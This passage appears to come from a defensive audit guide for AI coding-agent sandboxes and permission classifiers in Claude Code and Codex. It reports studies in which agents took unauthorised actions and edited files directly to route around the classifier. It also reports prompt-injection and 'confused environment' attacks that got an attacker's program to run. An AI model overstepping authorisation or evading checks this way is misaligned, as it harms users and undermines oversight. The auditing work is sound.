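| Have the agent create an empty marker file outside the workspace with a shell command | The operating system refuses and no file appears | That hooks, file tools and MCP servers face the same limit |
| Have a command contact a harmless domain that the settings should block | The connection fails | That data can't leave through an allowed site or another component |
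| Remove a package that the sandbox needs, then start the agent | The agent refuses to start | That it would notice a sandbox that starts with the wrong rules |
| Put a decoy credential where real ones usually sit, and have a command read it | The read fails | That no real credential is readable somewhere else |
| Look up each of these attempts in the logs | Every attempt appears, with the decision and the result | That the logs cover components that don't write to them |
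| Restore a deleted test file and revoke a test token | The file returns and the token stops working | That anybody would notice a real incident in time |

Each test of whether a control blocks an action needs a comparison run with the control off. If the marker file can't be created in that run either, or the test domain is down, a failure with the control on is not evidence that the control works.

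The auditor also has to confirm that the agent attempted a forbidden action. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a rules file, and in some runs with a gate, which is software that refuses forbidden requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, so the agents did attempt forbidden actions and the gate stopped them. With neutral instructions and no gate, the agents took forbidden actions in only 4 of 60 runs. At that rate, an auditor who ran ten trials with no control would see no violations about half the time, and might wrongly conclude that a control was working.

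The `codex sandbox` command in Codex avoids this problem by running a program inside the sandbox without involving the model. On macOS, it can also log what the sandbox denied. With Claude Code, the auditor asks the agent to run an exact command, then checks the transcript for the attempt and the operating system's error message.

The dependency check works only on Linux or Windows Subsystem for Linux. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox uses a built-in framework, so there is no package to remove. Claude Code looks for missing packages at startup, according to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, so the auditor has to restart it after removing one. If `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` is set to true, Claude Code should refuse to start. If not, it will probably run without a sandbox, and the auditor has found a setting to fix.

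A useful decoy is a fake key that alerts its owner when anyone tries to use it. In Claude Code, the first attempt to read the key will probably succeed, because the sandbox doesn't block credential files by default. The auditor can then block the folder containing the key and try again, once with a shell command and once with the built-in file tool, which follows separate rules. If there are no alerts, nobody has used the key, though somebody may have copied it.

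According to OpenAI, Codex's event export has to be turned on, after which it records each tool decision, whether the configuration or the user made it, and the result. Soldani's handbook describes a similar export for Claude Code, in which every event raised during a prompt carries that prompt's identifier, so an auditor can reconstruct what followed from one instruction. Comparing logs from both ends of a connection can also help show whether a gate works. In one run in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the gate's log held seven refused attempts and the log of the service behind it held none, as expected from a working gate.

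*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a post by the security company Gridinsoft, points out that closing the terminal doesn't invalidate a copied credential. The rehearsal should therefore include using a different device to revoke the test token at the service that issued it, then trying the token to check that it no longer works.

According to the residual-risk statement for the example laptop, nobody has tested what happens if the firewall stops. The developer can test this by revoking the tracker token, stopping the firewall and requesting a harmless site that isn't on the firewall's list. If the page loads, the virtual machine has a route to the internet that doesn't depend on the firewall, and somebody should remove that route before issuing a new token.

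### When to repeat the checks

The results apply only to the configuration tested. A new version of the harness, a new model or reviewer, a new hook or MCP server, or an operating-system update can change them. Ordinary use can also change them. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) found that answering an approval prompt in Claude Code can change the stored rules that govern later actions. A machine that passed every check may therefore have looser rules a few days later, even though nobody opened the settings.

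The same study tested two ways to limit this. One made approval for the site last only for the session, and the other used the company's central settings to restrict network access to the company's own list. The test file did not reach an outside service in any of the six runs of each. If each outcome were a matter of chance, six runs with no failures would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. A fixed rule should behave the same way each time, so the result is stronger than that figure suggests, but only for the versions and settings tested.

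A changed default can invalidate a threat model even if every control still works. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on other plans also started in auto mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans would default to it a week later.

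The first threat model for the example laptop assumed that the developer read each command before approving it. If the developer had been on a Team plan and had never chosen a default mode, new sessions in late August would have started in auto mode. That would have made the assumption false, even though the laptop's files, credentials and network had not changed.

The team would then have to revise the threat model in three places, even though the change may well make the laptop safer. It would have to replace the assumption about the developer with one about a classifier and its miss rate. The inventory would need to list the actions that skip the classifier, such as most edits inside the workspace. The estimate of remaining risk would need new figures, because people and auto mode miss different proportions of dangerous actions.

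Users who had pinned a default kept it. Administrators can also set the mode centrally with `defaultMode`, or turn auto mode off with `disableAutoMode`. After each update, somebody should start a new session and check its mode.

### Findings for four claims

| Vendor's words | Kind of claim | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "On every measure we tested, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review" (auto mode, August 2026) | Comparative | Holds for people clicking through many prompts; not shown for careful review |
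| "none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded" (Claude Code 2.1.205, July 2026) | Absolute, about one test | Holds for that test; other evidence contradicts it as a general claim |
| "the operating system enforces that boundary for every Bash command" (Claude Code sandbox, June 2026) | Absolute | Holds only under stated settings |
| "By default, the agent runs with network access turned off" (Codex, June 2026) | Absolute | Holds for local commands, but not for everything the agent does |

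The findings for the two sandboxes come from the vendors' documentation, so an auditor still has to confirm them on the installed version.

### Is auto mode at least as safe as an average user?

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode is "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". This is a lower standard than being as safe as a user who reads the prompts.

Two of Anthropic's comparisons included human decisions: the study of 1,053 testers, and the review of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Auto mode did better in both. In its announcement, Anthropic also lists outside security testing among the measures on which auto mode matched or beat human approval. But the results it reports from Apollo Research compare the classifier before and after an improvement, and Trajectory Labs compared permission modes and products. Neither set of results includes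 people approving actions, so neither shows how auto mode compares with human approval.

It is also unclear how closely the testers resemble an average user. The article calls them "paid professional testers", but a chart caption that Willison transcribed in August called them "paid developers". An auditor should ask Anthropic which description is right, since a developer is more likely to recognise a destructive command.

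The claim holds for the situation Anthropic measured best, in which an obviously dangerous command appears in a long run of routine prompts. Applying it to all manual review goes too far. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and the August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

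### The stress test with an 81% miss rate

The most unfavourable independent figure for auto mode comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, submitted on 4 April, eleven days after the research preview began. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets, the scale or the level of risk was not. The requests involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services or clearing out build files.

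Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the research, explains that the agent ran on Sonnet 4.6. A Claude Opus model then judged whether each of the agent's 253 actions was authorised, and people checked its judgements. The miss rate was 81.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. The published totals and percentages allow a fuller breakdown:

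| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits in the workspace, which skip the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Almost half of the misses were file edits that the classifier never received. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often edited the underlying files to get the same effect. This was most common when agents were clearing out build files, a task in which auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

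Ji and colleagues don't regard this figure and Anthropic's 17% as contradictory, because the workloads were fundamentally different. Anthropic used real cases of overreach, whereas Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier therefore had to work out exactly what the user had authorised, which is where Anthropic's classifier had already gone wrong most often. Because the stress test consists largely of the cases that are hardest for auto mode, it is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use.

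According to Machine Heart, auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. It seems to respond more to the scale of an operation than to whether the target is right. A developer worried about the agent deleting a single wrong branch should therefore rely on the Git host's protections.

After Apollo's tests, Anthropic made the classifier check whether the destination of a push was public, private or trusted, and gave it explicit rules for secrets. The classifier also runs on a newer model, and newer agents overreach less often. A current version would therefore be likely to do better than 81%.

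The treatment of file edits has changed less. As of November, ordinary edits inside the workspace still skipped the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions (36%). Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them through version control. That is a good argument for source code that somebody reads before anyone runs it, but a weaker one for a file that another program acts on as soon as it changes. An auditor should record the current miss rate on ambiguous requests as untested until somebody repeats the experiment on the installed version.

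### No successes in 720 runs, and 60% to 80% in 15

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that "no attack in an independent evaluation was successful against any of our models". Further down, it says that it commissioned Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts against each of three models. An auditor should copy the detailed version, because "any of our models" covers more than the three tested and "independent" omits the fact that Anthropic commissioned the evaluation.

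On 26 August, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed on his blog, Embrace The Red, that asking Claude Code to summarise a hostile web page could end with an attacker's program running on the user's computer. He used Opus 5 in auto mode, one of the combinations that had scored zero a month earlier. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each and succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts.

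Five runs give only a very rough estimate of an attack's success rate. For a variant that worked three times out of five, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95%. Rehberger described the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Gridinsoft notes that five runs can establish that an attack worked under those conditions, but not how likely any reader is to be attacked successfully.

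Both results can be true for several reasons:

- **The attacks had different targets.** The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7. Rehberger designed his for Opus 5 in auto mode. Anthropic's own figures show how much persistence helps an attacker. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts.
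- **The agent may never have followed a hostile instruction.** Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first presented the result as a prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a reader's objection that the model hadn't obeyed any text on the site. He now calls it a confused environment attack, in which the agent's surroundings turn its own reasonable steps into harm. A test of resistance to hostile instructions would not necessarily include one.
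- **Each step looked harmless.** Auto mode judges actions mostly one at a time and, in the design Anthropic described in March, without the results that tools return. A harmful sequence can therefore pass if every action in it looks acceptable.
- **The tests counted different things.** Trajectory Labs counted only actions that would have caused irreversible harm. Rehberger counted getting his own program to run, and used it to open the Calculator app.

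Rehberger's result refutes the broader idea that a user in auto mode can safely point the agent at any web page, but the zero still holds as the result of one test. The AI Now Institute reported in July 2026 that prompt injections in an outside code library led Claude Code in auto mode (up to version 2.1.199) and Codex with Auto-review (version 0.142.4) to run an attacker's program during a security review.

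Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience with a best-effort classifier, and "not a security guarantee". Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, adds that Anthropic closed the report as informative and regards operating-system isolation and network egress control as the real boundary. These are second-hand accounts of a private reply. The Next Web found no public response from Anthropic when it covered the story, and Anthropic did not answer The Register's request for comment.

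The reply is consistent with the statement in the announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". Anthropic doesn't treat this attack as a flaw, so nobody should expect a fix, and Anthropic appears not to have announced one since. An auditor should record newer versions as untested against the attack, because an update may have stopped it by accident or left it working.

Auto mode also interfered with recovery. According to Willison, in a few of Rehberger's runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A recovery plan shouldn't depend on the agent to repair the damage it causes. On the example laptop, the developer can pause the virtual machine from the Mac, which doesn't require permission from anything running inside it.

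### Does the operating system enforce the sandbox for every shell command?

Anthropic's June 2026 page on Claude Code's sandbox opens by stating that the sandbox lets Claude run "most shell commands" without asking. It then promises that the operating system enforces the boundary for every Bash command and its child processes. Further down, the same page describes several kinds of command that run outside the boundary, so the word "every" needs conditions:

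- The user or the company has turned the sandbox on.
- `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` is true, so that Claude Code doesn't continue without a sandbox.
- `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is false, so that the agent can't retry a blocked command outside it.
- `excludedCommands` is empty, including in any project's own settings.
- The agent isn't running on native Windows, where the sandbox doesn't exist.

Claude Code combines settings from the company, the user and the project, so reading one file isn't enough. One tab of the `/sandbox` panel shows the combined settings, and another shows "Strict sandbox mode" when the retry is off. If the conditions hold and the marker-file and network checks give the expected results, the auditor can record that the claim holds under those settings.

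This finding covers only shell commands, so it would still be true on a laptop where a hook could read every file. It also doesn't show whether the permitted folders and sites are safe, because the operating system enforces the rules whether or not they were chosen carefully.

### Does Codex have network access off by default?

OpenAI's sentence refers to "the agent", but the setting it describes controls the commands the agent runs. In Codex's default mode for editing a workspace, those commands can't open network connections unless the user approves or the configuration allows it. Codex itself still has to contact OpenAI's model service.

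It also has web search on by default. The search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Outside text can therefore reach the model even with "network access turned off". Setting `web_search` to `"disabled"` removes this source.

MCP servers and app connectors are another exception, because they run outside the command sandbox and may contact other services. Codex can ask for approval before a connector call that has side effects, but it relies on the connector's own description to identify them, so an inaccurate description could let a call through without a prompt. In Codex's cloud service, the setup phase has network access before the agent starts work, so the claim needs a separate entry for that service.

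To check a local installation, the auditor can confirm that the configuration doesn't set `network_access` to true, then use `codex sandbox` to request a harmless page under the agent's permissions. The request should fail inside the sandbox and succeed outside it. The auditor should then record the result with the web search setting and a list of the installed MCP servers and connectors. A more accurate version of OpenAI's sentence would be: "By default, commands that Codex runs on your computer can't use the network without approval. Codex can still search a stored copy of the web, and any connectors you add may go online."
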